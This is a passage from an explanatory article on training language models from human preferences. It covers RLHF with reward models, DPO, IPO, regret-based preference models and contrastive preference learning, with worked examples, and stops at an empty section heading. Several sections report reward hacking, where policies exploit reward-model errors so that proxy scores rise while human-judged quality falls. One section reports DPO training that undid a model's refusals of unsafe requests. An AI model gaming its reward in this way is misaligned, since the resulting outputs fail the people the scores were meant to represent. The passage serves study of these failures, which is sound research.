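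Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of cases, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

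Most of these judges had also supplied the training data, so the model might have learned only their particular preferences. Ouyang and colleagues therefore hired a separate group, who preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. They also trained reward models on data from four fifths of the labellers at a time. These models predicted 72.4% of those labellers' choices and 69.6% of the choices of the remaining fifth.

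The pipeline also works outside OpenAI. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reproduced the summarisation work with Pythia, a family of openly available language models.

### When the score rises and the summaries get worse

As with the frozen Atari reward model, reinforcement learning changes the policy to raise its score, even where the reward model is wrong. Stiennon and colleagues found one such error in their own reward model. When people edited a summary to make it better and shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Training on those scores can therefore push a policy to write longer summaries than people want.

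"Learning to summarize from human feedback" tested how far a policy could be optimised against a reward model. It trained several policies on an earlier reward model, with penalties of different strengths, and asked labellers to judge the summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, people liked them less, although the reward model's predicted preference stayed high. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

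Measuring overoptimisation precisely with human labels would be very expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead replaced human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of those labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy and tracked how the gold score changed.

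They did this in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the original model writes $n$ answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$ as the distance from the initial policy, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

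The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted separately for each method, and this $\beta$ isn't the penalty weight. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ how quickly errors in the proxy reduce it. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.25 for best-of-$n$, the gold score would rise to 1 at $d = 2$ and fall back to zero at $d = 4$. The peak would come from choosing the best of about 150 answers, since the KL divergence of best-of-$n$ is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

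Larger reward models reached higher gold scores. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. The constants changed less regularly with data size than with reward model size, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the experiments gave no explicit law for the number of comparisons. A larger policy gained less from training than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

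Two of the results complicate the use of KL divergence as a safety margin. First, PPO moved much further from the initial policy than best-of-$n$ did for the same change in score, so a limit that suits one method may be wrong for the other. Second, the KL penalty made the policy stop moving sooner, as ending the training early would have done, but didn't produce a better gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that the second result could depend heavily on their training settings.

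They also considered whether random error in the proxy could explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Then, on average, half of any gain in the proxy score is real, so the true score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. Something else must therefore cause the observed decline, such as errors that grow as the policy moves away from the compared responses. The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that learn the policy directly.

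### Returning to people every week

The obvious remedy is to have people judge the new policy's responses. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic did this with models of up to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers held conversations with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. In one task they picked the more helpful reply, and in the other they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful one.

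The data came in three parts. The first used early models, and the second used best-of-$n$ sampling against early reward models. For the third, the team updated the reward model and the policy roughly once a week, collected crowdworkers' choices on the new policy's outputs, and used those choices in the next update. This weekly cycle is much closer to the batches that Ziegler and colleagues had proposed than to their original continuous system.

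Crowdworkers clearly preferred the models from the weekly rounds to those trained on the fixed data. The rounds also supplied more high-quality replies, which a reward model needs to distinguish good replies from very good ones. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes how a reward model trained on an initial model's mostly low-scoring outputs becomes unreliable at high scores. Because more rounds also mean more labels, Bai and colleagues ran further experiments with the amount of data held fixed, and report that these supported their conclusion. In a separate comparison, crowdworkers preferred the final model's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, though the team advises treating this figure with caution.

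Bai and colleagues also devised a test for over-optimisation that needs no gold model. They split the human comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, trained a policy against one and scored it with both. The scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training scored the policy higher than the other did. The test can't detect errors that both reward models share, such as those caused by a preference for length throughout the data.

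Collecting human judgments in every round is slow and expensive. Groups that can't afford it sometimes use a model fitted to public comparisons instead, as Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) do in *RLHF Workflow*.

### Reweighting the comparisons already collected

In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) try to update the reward model without new labels or new responses. They point out that even unlimited comparisons of the initial model's responses may not produce the best reward model for the responses the policy writes later. A reward model that can't reproduce human preferences exactly has to make errors somewhere, and fitting it to the initial model's responses makes it most accurate on those.

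Their solution is importance weighting, a standard statistical technique for using data from one distribution to estimate something about another. Each stored comparison counts in proportion to how much more likely the current policy $\pi^i$ is to produce that pair than the initial policy $\pi^1$ was:

$$w = \frac{\pi^i(y_w \mid x)\,\pi^i(y_l \mid x)}{\pi^1(y_w \mid x)\,\pi^1(y_l \mid x)}$$

In the example with three answers, the probability of A fell from 0.5 to 0.36 and that of B rose from 0.3 to 0.59. A comparison between A and B would get a weight of about 1.4. A comparison between A and C would get only about 0.2, because the new policy rarely gives C.

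Refitting the reward model after every policy update would take too much computation, so Ackermann and colleagues refit it after every 100,000 training samples. Each time, they also make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, since the refitted reward model should be accurate near that policy. A gold reward model supplied the labels and evaluated the final policies. The table shows how often it rated the policies' answers above the reference answers in each dataset.

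| Task and model | Standard training | With two refits |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Reddit summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Reddit summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Reddit summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three runs and the others show one run each. When GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial language model, supplied the labels and the final judgements instead, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%, but no people judged any of these policies.

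It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the weights. For long responses, the weights can be enormous or tiny, so a few comparisons could dominate the fitting. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raise them to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014. In a single-run test on Reddit summaries, standard training won 59.6% of the time. Moving the reference for the penalty, without refitting the reward model, raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with one refit and 71.7% with two, so most of the gain in that test came from the new reference. Weakening the original penalty also helped, but less than the full method.

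The correction also needs the probability of every stored response under the model that wrote it. A developer who has bought or downloaded comparisons of other models' responses often can't calculate those probabilities.

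## Direct preference optimisation

The staged pipeline keeps four networks running during reinforcement learning: the policy, the frozen reference policy, the reward model and the value function. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that needs only the first two. DPO trains a language model on stored comparisons with an ordinary classification loss. It has the same objective as the pipeline, a high reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, but it uses the policy's own probabilities in place of the reward model's scores. In an early test on Reddit posts, GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries over human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's.

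### Solving for the reward

The derivation starts from the formula for the best policy under the KL penalty:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The pipeline uses this formula in one direction only, from a reward to the policy that maximises it. Rafailov and colleagues turned it round.

1. Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for the reward gives

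$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

2. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same term $\beta \log Z(x)$, so it cancels:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right)$$

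3. The program puts the policy it is training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the unknown $\pi^*$ and makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. Write $y_w$ for the preferred answer, $y_l$ for the rejected one, and $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the ratio of the trained policy's probability to the reference policy's. The loss for one comparison is then

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big).$$

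The second step matters most because it removes $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible answer that nobody can compute for a real prompt. The example with three answers and $\beta = 1$ shows that removing it loses nothing useful. The log-ratios below come from unrounded probabilities.

| Answer | Reference probability | Best probability | Log-ratio | Original reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.36 | −0.33 | 1 |
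| B | 0.3 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 2 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.05 | −1.33 | 0 |

Every log-ratio is 1.33 below the original reward, which is $\log Z$ for $Z = 3.78$. The differences are unchanged, so B is still 1 above A and 2 above C.

The quantity $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ is the implicit reward. Adding a constant for each prompt to a reward function changes neither the comparisons nor the best policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that among all the reward functions that differ only by such constants, exactly one is an implicit reward. So giving up the separate reward model doesn't restrict which preferences the method can represent, provided the reference policy gives every answer some probability.

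### One comparison in numbers

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, the default in the original experiments, and after some training the log-ratio is +2 for the preferred answer and −1 for the rejected one. The policy is then 7.4 times as likely as the reference to give the preferred answer, and 0.37 times as likely to give the rejected one. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3, so the predicted probability of the person's choice is $\sigma(0.3) = 0.57$ and the loss is $-\ln 0.57 = 0.55$. Before training, the policy equals the reference, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is 0.69.

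The gradient shows what the next update does:

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\beta\, \sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The bracketed term raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$ is the predicted probability of the choice the person didn't make, here 0.43, so surprising choices change the policy most, as they do when fitting a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing this factor could make the model's output degenerate.

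With $\beta$ at 0.1, the factor shrinks slowly. Predicting the choice with probability 0.9 requires a gap of 22 between the log-ratios, which means multiplying the relative odds of the two answers by about 3.5 billion. The change per token can still be small. If both answers are 200 tokens long, it is enough to raise the probability of each token in the preferred answer by about 5.5% and lower the probability of each token in the rejected one by as much.

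The method has two stages. First, the starting model writes pairs of answers and people choose between them. Developers then train the model by minimising the loss on the stored choices. In its basic form, the method generates no text during training. Many developers use public comparisons of answers that another model wrote. For that case, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the preferred answers and use it as the reference, so that the reference doesn't give the stored answers too low a probability.

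DPO can reuse old comparisons without a distance function because a language model can compute the probability of any stored text, even text it would rarely generate.

### What the derivation assumes

The first assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, causes trouble when everyone agrees. If ten people compare two answers and all choose the same one, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the implicit rewards grows without limit. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) describes the mistake as concluding from a few one-sided labels that the preference is certain. If each person had a 90% chance of choosing that answer, all ten would still agree on it about a third of the time. Most datasets have a single label per pair, so nearly every pair looks unanimous.

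The derivation also assumes that the probability of every answer to every prompt can be adjusted freely. A real network shares its weights between prompts and may not be able to represent the best policy. In that case, the policy with the lowest loss may not have the highest reward after the penalty, because the loss measures errors on the stored pairs, while the objective weights answers by how often the policy gives them.

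Finally, the preference data have to cover the answers the policy might give. If people compare A with B and never see C, the loss depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's. A policy that gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.036, 0.059 and 0.905 has exactly the same loss as the best policy, because A and B are both ten times less likely than under the best policy. But it gives C, the worst answer, nine times out of ten, and its reward after the penalty is −1.02 instead of 1.33. Reinforcement learning would penalise this shift because it computes the penalty on answers the policy has just written, most of which would be C, whereas DPO applies its penalty only through the answers in the dataset.

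Training starts at the reference policy and takes small steps, so it rarely ends up that far away, but the loss doesn't prevent it. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) analyses a single gradient step and finds that an answer missing from the data gets no preference signal. Its probability can still change, because probabilities must add up to 1.

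### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

In the worked example, log-ratios of +2 and −1 gave a loss of 0.55. Log-ratios of −4 and −7 give the same loss because the gap is still 3, but the preferred answer now has about 2% of its original probability. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it likelihood displacement when the average log-probability of the preferred answers falls along with the loss.

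Whether a fall in the probability of a preferred answer is a problem depends on which answers gain that probability. In the three-answer example, people would choose A over C 73% of the time, but the best policy gives A less often than the reference does because B is better than both.

Razin and colleagues looked for the effect in a very simple setting. They gave each model one statement, and it output a single token for agreement or disagreement. They first fine-tuned the model on the preferred tokens, then trained it with DPO on one prompt. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

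| Model | Preferred and rejected token | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes, No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | a variant of "no", but also "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes, No | 0.99 → 0.77 | variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | variants of "no", but also "yes" and "yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
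| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | variants of "sure", but also "maybe", "no" and "never" |

When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the probability moved to harmless variants, such as the same word with a space in front. When they had similar meanings, some of it moved to words that meant the opposite. Earlier work had attributed such shifts to long answers, large datasets or limited model capacity, but this experiment shows that they can occur without long answers or large datasets.

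The explanation lies in how a language model scores words. It turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding, and gives each possible next token a score equal to the inner product of that list with a list belonging to the token. Suppose the tokens' lists have only two entries: "No" is (−2, 1), "Never" is (−3, 0) and "Yes" is (2, 1). To favour "No" over "Never", the update shifts the hidden embedding in the direction of their difference, (1, 1). The negative meaning that the two words share has dropped out of this difference. A small step in that direction changes the score of "Never" by −3 units, "No" by −1 and "Yes" by +3. The gap between "No" and "Never" has widened, as the loss demands, and "Yes" has gained most. (The update also changes the tokens' own lists, which this sketch leaves out.)

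The same thing can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate on a test set fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They devised a score for how similar the model's internal representations of the two answers in a pair are. To compute it, they sum the hidden embeddings over each answer, take the inner product of the two sums and subtract the squared length of the preferred answer's sum. Removing the pairs with the highest scores prevented the fall in refusals, and worked better than adding a loss term that directly rewards the preferred answer's probability.

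According to *DPO-Shift* (2025), the probability of preferred answers falls on test data as well as training data. Longer training doesn't usually reverse this decline. In the experiments of *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the preferred answers that lost probability in the first pass through the data kept losing it in each of the next three. That paper proposes a loss, SquaredPO, that penalises a preferred answer more strongly as its probability falls.

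### A target for the gap

The best-known modification of DPO, identity preference optimisation (IPO), deals with the gap that grows without end. Azar and colleagues proposed it in 2023. As *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) sets out, they replaced the reward with the probability that an answer beats one from some fixed policy $\mu$:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[P(y \succ y')\big] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

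Here $\tau$ is the weight of the penalty. The best policy has the same exponential form as before. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) uses this form to show that the gap between the log-ratios of two answers equals the difference between their rewards, divided by $\tau$. Since these rewards are probabilities, they differ by at most 1, and the gap can't exceed $1/\tau$.

The win probabilities are unknown, so the program uses each recorded choice as a crude estimate. Taken in one order, a comparison counts as a win and suggests a gap of $1/\tau$. Taken in the other order, it counts as no win and suggests a gap of 0. The least-squares compromise lies halfway between, which gives the loss

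$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2.$$

With $\tau = 0.1$, the target is a gap of 5. At the gap of 3 in the worked example, the loss is 4 and training widens the gap. At a gap of 8, the loss is 9 and training narrows it, whereas DPO would keep widening it. The next table shows where the two losses settle for a single pair of answers, with $\beta$ and $\tau$ both at 0.1.

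| Share of people choosing the first answer | Gap under DPO | Gap under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 8.5 | 2 |
| 90% | 22 | 4 |
| 100% | grows without limit | 5 |

Some of the evidence that this helps comes from small constructed problems. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes an experiment with a handful of made-up options in which DPO could overfit and IPO could avoid it. However, *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that IPO targets the same gap whether the preferred answer is far better or barely better, so it learns too much from close comparisons and too little from clear ones.

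The target is also relative to the reference policy. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a policy can reach zero loss and still rank a pair wrongly. With a target of 5, training multiplies the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's by $e^5$, or about 148. If the reference policy gave the rejected answer 400 times the probability of the preferred one, the trained policy still gives it about 2.7 times as much.

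IPO doesn't stop preferred answers from becoming less likely. Its loss, like DPO's, depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-ratios, so log-ratios of −4 and −7 give the same loss as +2 and −1. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the general point that IPO keeps the ratio between two answers near its reference value, but not the probability of either. When Razin and colleagues repeated their single-token experiment with IPO, they got similar results. Better remedies are to remove pairs that look too alike or to make the loss depend on the preferred answer's own probability.

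### Summed reward or regret

DPO compares complete answers to one prompt. A clip of a robot shows only part of a longer task, so it is less obvious what a preference between two clips means. Most reward learning assumes that the person compares the total reward within each clip. Suppose the tea arm is rewarded only when the cup reaches the guest. A clip of the arm carrying the cup towards her and a clip of it carrying the cup away both have a total reward of 0. The model therefore predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either clip, though most would prefer the first.

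In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox and colleagues proposed that people compare regret instead. Let $V^*(s)$ be the return that the best policy would earn from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the return from first taking action $a$ and then following the best policy. The regret of a clip adds up what each action gave away:

$$\text{regret}(\xi) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big], \qquad P(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2) = \sigma\big(\text{regret}(\xi_2) - \text{regret}(\xi_1)\big)$$

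A clip that contains only optimal actions has a regret of 0. If actions have deterministic outcomes, the regret is the best return available at the start of the clip minus the sum of the rewards collected during the clip and the best return still available at its end.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026), use a driving game that shows the difference. Each move subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1 and reaching the goal adds 50. Suppose the car is six moves from the goal, so the best available return is 44. One clip shows the car driving two moves the wrong way to pick up a coin, and the other shows it driving two moves towards the goal.

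| Clip | Summed reward | Best return from the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Away from the goal, with a coin | −1 | 42 | 3 |
| Towards the goal | −2 | 46 | 0 |

By summed reward, 73% of people should choose the coin. By regret, 95% should choose the other clip.

Knox and colleagues collected comparisons from people in a grid world and fitted both the regret model and the summed-reward model to them. The regret model predicted people's choices better, and the rewards learned with it led to policies that scored higher on the task's true reward. They also proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret identify a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. Comparisons based on summed reward can fail to identify such a reward if people never make mistakes, if runs can vary in length, or if each clip is a single step. Variable length causes this problem because the comparisons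 don't determine the constant in each step's reward.

Chance played no part in that grid world, so the human data cannot distinguish regret from a third possibility, that people judge a clip by how much it improved the prospects. The two judgements can differ when luck affects the outcome. For example, buying a lottery ticket that happens to win is a bad decision with a good outcome. The regret model predicts that people will mark it down, but Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge it either way, depending on the wording of the question. The regret model also assumes that people recognise optimal behaviour when they see it, which is doubtful when they know little about the task.

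### Contrastive preference learning

Regret is convenient as well as plausible. It already includes the long-term consequences of an action, whereas a reward gives little guidance on what to do next until reinforcement learning has worked those consequences out. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) used this to extend direct policy learning from single answers to sequences of actions.

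They work with a version of reinforcement learning in which the policy earns a bonus for staying random, weighted by $\alpha$. The optimal advantage $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$ is the regret of one action with its sign reversed. In this setting it has a simple relation to the best policy:

$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

Substituting this into the regret model removes the advantage, as DPO removed the reward. What remains is a loss for the policy alone:

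$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\sum_{\xi^+} \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) - \sum_{\xi^-} \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right)$$

Here $\xi^+$ is the preferred clip and $\xi^-$ the rejected one. In an example with $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ both equal to 1, the policy gives the three actions in the preferred clip probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, so their product is 0.1. If the product for the rejected clip is 0.01, the predicted chance that the person prefers $\xi^+$ is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01) = 0.91.

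DPO is the special case in which each clip is one action and both clips start from the same state. Once a reference policy is added to the penalty, the value $V^*(s)$ cancels in the same way as $\beta \log Z(x)$. For a single answer to a prompt, summed reward and regret predict the same choices, so the choice between them hardly affects ordinary language-model training, though it could matter for conversations of several turns.

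With limited data, contrastive preference learning (CPL) has the same weakness as DPO, because the policy can assign any amount of probability to actions that appear in no clip without affecting the loss. Hejna and colleagues address this by multiplying the rejected clip's sum by a number $\lambda$ below 1, usually 0.5. Suppose the sums of log-probabilities are −2.3 for the preferred clip and −4.6 for the rejected one. Lowering both by 3 doesn't change the plain loss, but with $\lambda$ at 0.5 it raises the loss from 0.69 to 1.70, which discourages the policy from abandoning the behaviour in the data.

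"Contrastive Preference Learning" tested its method, CPL, on six simulated robot-arm tasks, using recordings of policies that succeeded in 16% to 60% of attempts, depending on the task. A program compared 64-step clips by their estimated regret. The main baseline, P-IQL, learned a reward from the same comparisons and then trained a policy by reinforcement learning on the recorded data.

- With readings of the robot's state and one comparison for every two clips, CPL did better than earlier methods on five of the six tasks.
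- With camera images and every possible pair of clips labelled, CPL beat P-IQL on four tasks and tied on one.
- With images and few comparisons, the two were about equal on most tasks.

When learning from images, CPL trained 2.1 million parameters in 10.2 hours and P-IQL trained 9.6 million in 16.5 hours. These results are the peak of each averaged learning curve, so achieving them in practice requires knowing when to stop training. The labels also followed the regret model that CPL assumes, though Hejna and colleagues argue that such labels should help P-IQL too.

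In a second test, real people made 100 comparisons for each "expert" dataset and 500 for each "replay" dataset. Because there were so few comparisons, Hejna and colleagues first fitted a preference model to predict which of two whole clips a person would prefer, then used it to label many more pairs. Preference Transformer is another method that learns a reward first.

| Dataset | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
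|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, expert | 99.9 ± 6.2 | 110.2 ± 0.8 | 109.2 ± 0.2 |
| Walker, replay | 71.6 ± 5.9 | 76.6 ± 3.2 | 48.3 ± 3.7 |
| Hopper, expert | 88.6 ± 3.6 | 86.7 ± 6.8 | 109.1 ± 0.7 |
| Hopper, replay | 60.2 ± 20.6 | 78.9 ± 10.3 | 72.4 ± 3.1 |

CPL was far ahead on one dataset but far behind on another, the Walker replay data. Hejna and colleagues suspect the labels explain the poor result. A single person supplied them by following preplanned rules, which may not have matched regret. CPL also requires knowing how heavily the labeller discounts the future, which is hard to ask people about. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on the version of CPL with a reference policy.

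### Fitting people's choices to the model

If the answers don't fit the assumed model, a designer can look for a better model or try to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried the second course with summed reward and regret as targets. They wanted to leave what people value alone and change only how they turn it into a choice between clips. They tested three interventions:

- **Showing the numbers.** People saw each clip's summed reward or regret while they chose. Their choices came close to whichever model the researchers were aiming for. This only proves that the idea can work, because a designer who could calculate these numbers would already know the reward.
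- **Training.** People learned to judge clips by one of the models before they started. Their choices again came close to either model, and this method doesn't require a known reward during labelling.
- **Changing the question.** The researchers altered only the wording of the question. Choices moved towards the intended model, but the effect was statistically significant only for particular models in particular settings.

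One might object that this leads people to express preferences that aren't their own. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that no interface is neutral, and cite studies in which annotators changed their answers because they believed the answers would shape a learning system. In their own experiments, they held the underlying reward fixed and could check choices against it, but a company that collects preferences because it doesn't know the reward can't do this.

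Training may also fail to carry over from one task to another. In a follow-up experiment, people learned a model in one task and then had to apply it in a new one. For one of the two models, their choices in the new task didn't conform to the model at all, perhaps because the procedure had tired them out.

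## Direct and reward-based training compared head to head

DPO and the staged pipeline can learn from the same file of comparisons, so researchers can test whether it is worth fitting a reward model first. In most published tests, policies trained with a reward model do better than those trained with DPO, although in theory the extra step shouldn't help. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that a reward model gets all its information about people from the comparisons, so it can't add any. The responses that the policy writes later don't add any either, because the reward model labels them and people don't.

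### When both routes lead to the same policy

Swamy and colleagues prove that direct and reward-based training give the same policy under certain conditions. The reward model must be able to express the same set of rewards as the policy expresses implicitly. Both training procedures must reach the exact optimum, and if training penalizes moving away from a reference policy, the policy must be able to represent that optimum.

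In the earlier example with three answers, direct and reward-based training would reach the same best policy given unlimited comparisons. When comparisons are scarce, several policies may fit them equally well, but the set of such policies is the same for both methods.

### When one of the models is too limited

In practice, the policy and the reward model often differ in what they can represent. InstructGPT's largest policy had 175 billion parameters, and its reward model had 6 billion. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) determine whether direct or reward-based training performs better when one or both models can't represent the right solution, assuming unlimited comparisons and exact training.

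| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can express the best policy | Both routes reach it | DPO does at least as well, sometimes better |
| Policy can't | The reward-based route does at least as well, sometimes better | Either can win |

A made-up example shows how a limited policy hurts DPO. Suppose a chatbot can answer a question plainly or with a joke, and the reference policy does each half the time. A plain answer has a reward of 0. A quarter of the jokes are wonderful, with a reward of 8, and the rest fail, with a reward of −1. The policy can change how often it jokes but can't control which jokes it tells. Let $\beta$ be 1.

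- The average reward of a joke is 0.25 × 8 − 0.75 × 1 = 1.25. With the true rewards, reinforcement learning raises the share of jokes to $e^{1.25}/(1+e^{1.25})$, or 78%.
- A wonderful joke nearly always beats a plain answer, but a flat one does so only 27% of the time, so people prefer the joke in 45% of comparisons. DPO matches that rate and lowers the share of jokes to 45%.

After the penalty, the first policy scores 0.81 and the second 0.56. The unchanged reference policy would have scored 0.63. Comparing new answers wouldn't help DPO, because jokes would still win 45% of the time. Shi and colleagues prove more generally that new answers don't always eliminate this gap.

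A limited reward model causes the opposite problem. If it is too small to check arithmetic, for example, it may score right and wrong sums alike, so reinforcement learning can't use its scores to tell them apart. DPO can still learn the difference from the comparisons if the policy can represent it. When the reward model and the policy have exactly the same limits, the two methods perform equally well, though DPO can outperform both if people keep comparing the policy's latest responses.

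Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2-large, a model with 774 million parameters, using an existing harmlessness classifier as the true reward. They ran each experiment three times and used the version of DPO that samples new responses. Reward-based training did better when they froze half of the policy's layers, and DPO did better when they weakened the reward model by training only its last layers.

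### Why a reward may take less data to learn

Even if the reward model and the policy can both express the right solution, one may need more comparisons than the other to find it. In a maze example from Swamy and colleagues, judging a run only requires checking that it reached the exit without crossing a wall, but a policy has to choose the right turn in every cell. Similarly, for language models, the reward model scores a finished answer, while the policy's choice of each token has to reflect how good the likely continuations are, which depends on the reference model as well as the reward.

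Shi and colleagues prove that a reward model can learn from fewer comparisons than DPO in a small constructed task. Each answer has two tokens, and the reward for the first depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, the squared error in the reward differences can fall to about $k \log d / n$ for a reward model. For DPO it can't fall below about $d/n$, because the value of what follows the first token may depend on all the features. If 10 features out of 1,000 matter, these bounds are about 69/$n$ and 1,000/$n$, ignoring constant factors.

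The reward model's figure, however, assumes a fit limited to $k$ non-zero weights, and finding the best such fit can require searching every combination of features. A faster method guarantees only $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$. The proof of DPO's limit needs at least about $d^2$ comparisons, and with that many, the faster method's guarantee is no better than $d/n$. So the theory shows that a reward can take less data to learn, but not that it does in ordinary training. The experimental evidence is more encouraging. Shi and colleagues also trained GPT-2-large on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons from an existing safety dataset, and a separate reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward as the data became scarcer.

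Swamy and colleagues base their main hypothesis on the same idea. They propose that fitting a reward model finds a fairly simple reward, so reinforcement learning has to consider only policies that are best for simple rewards, whereas DPO searches among all policies. This requires a neural network to learn simple functions from fewer examples even when it is as large as the policy. They cite several lines of research suggesting that it does, but this remains an assumption.

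### Testing the rival explanations

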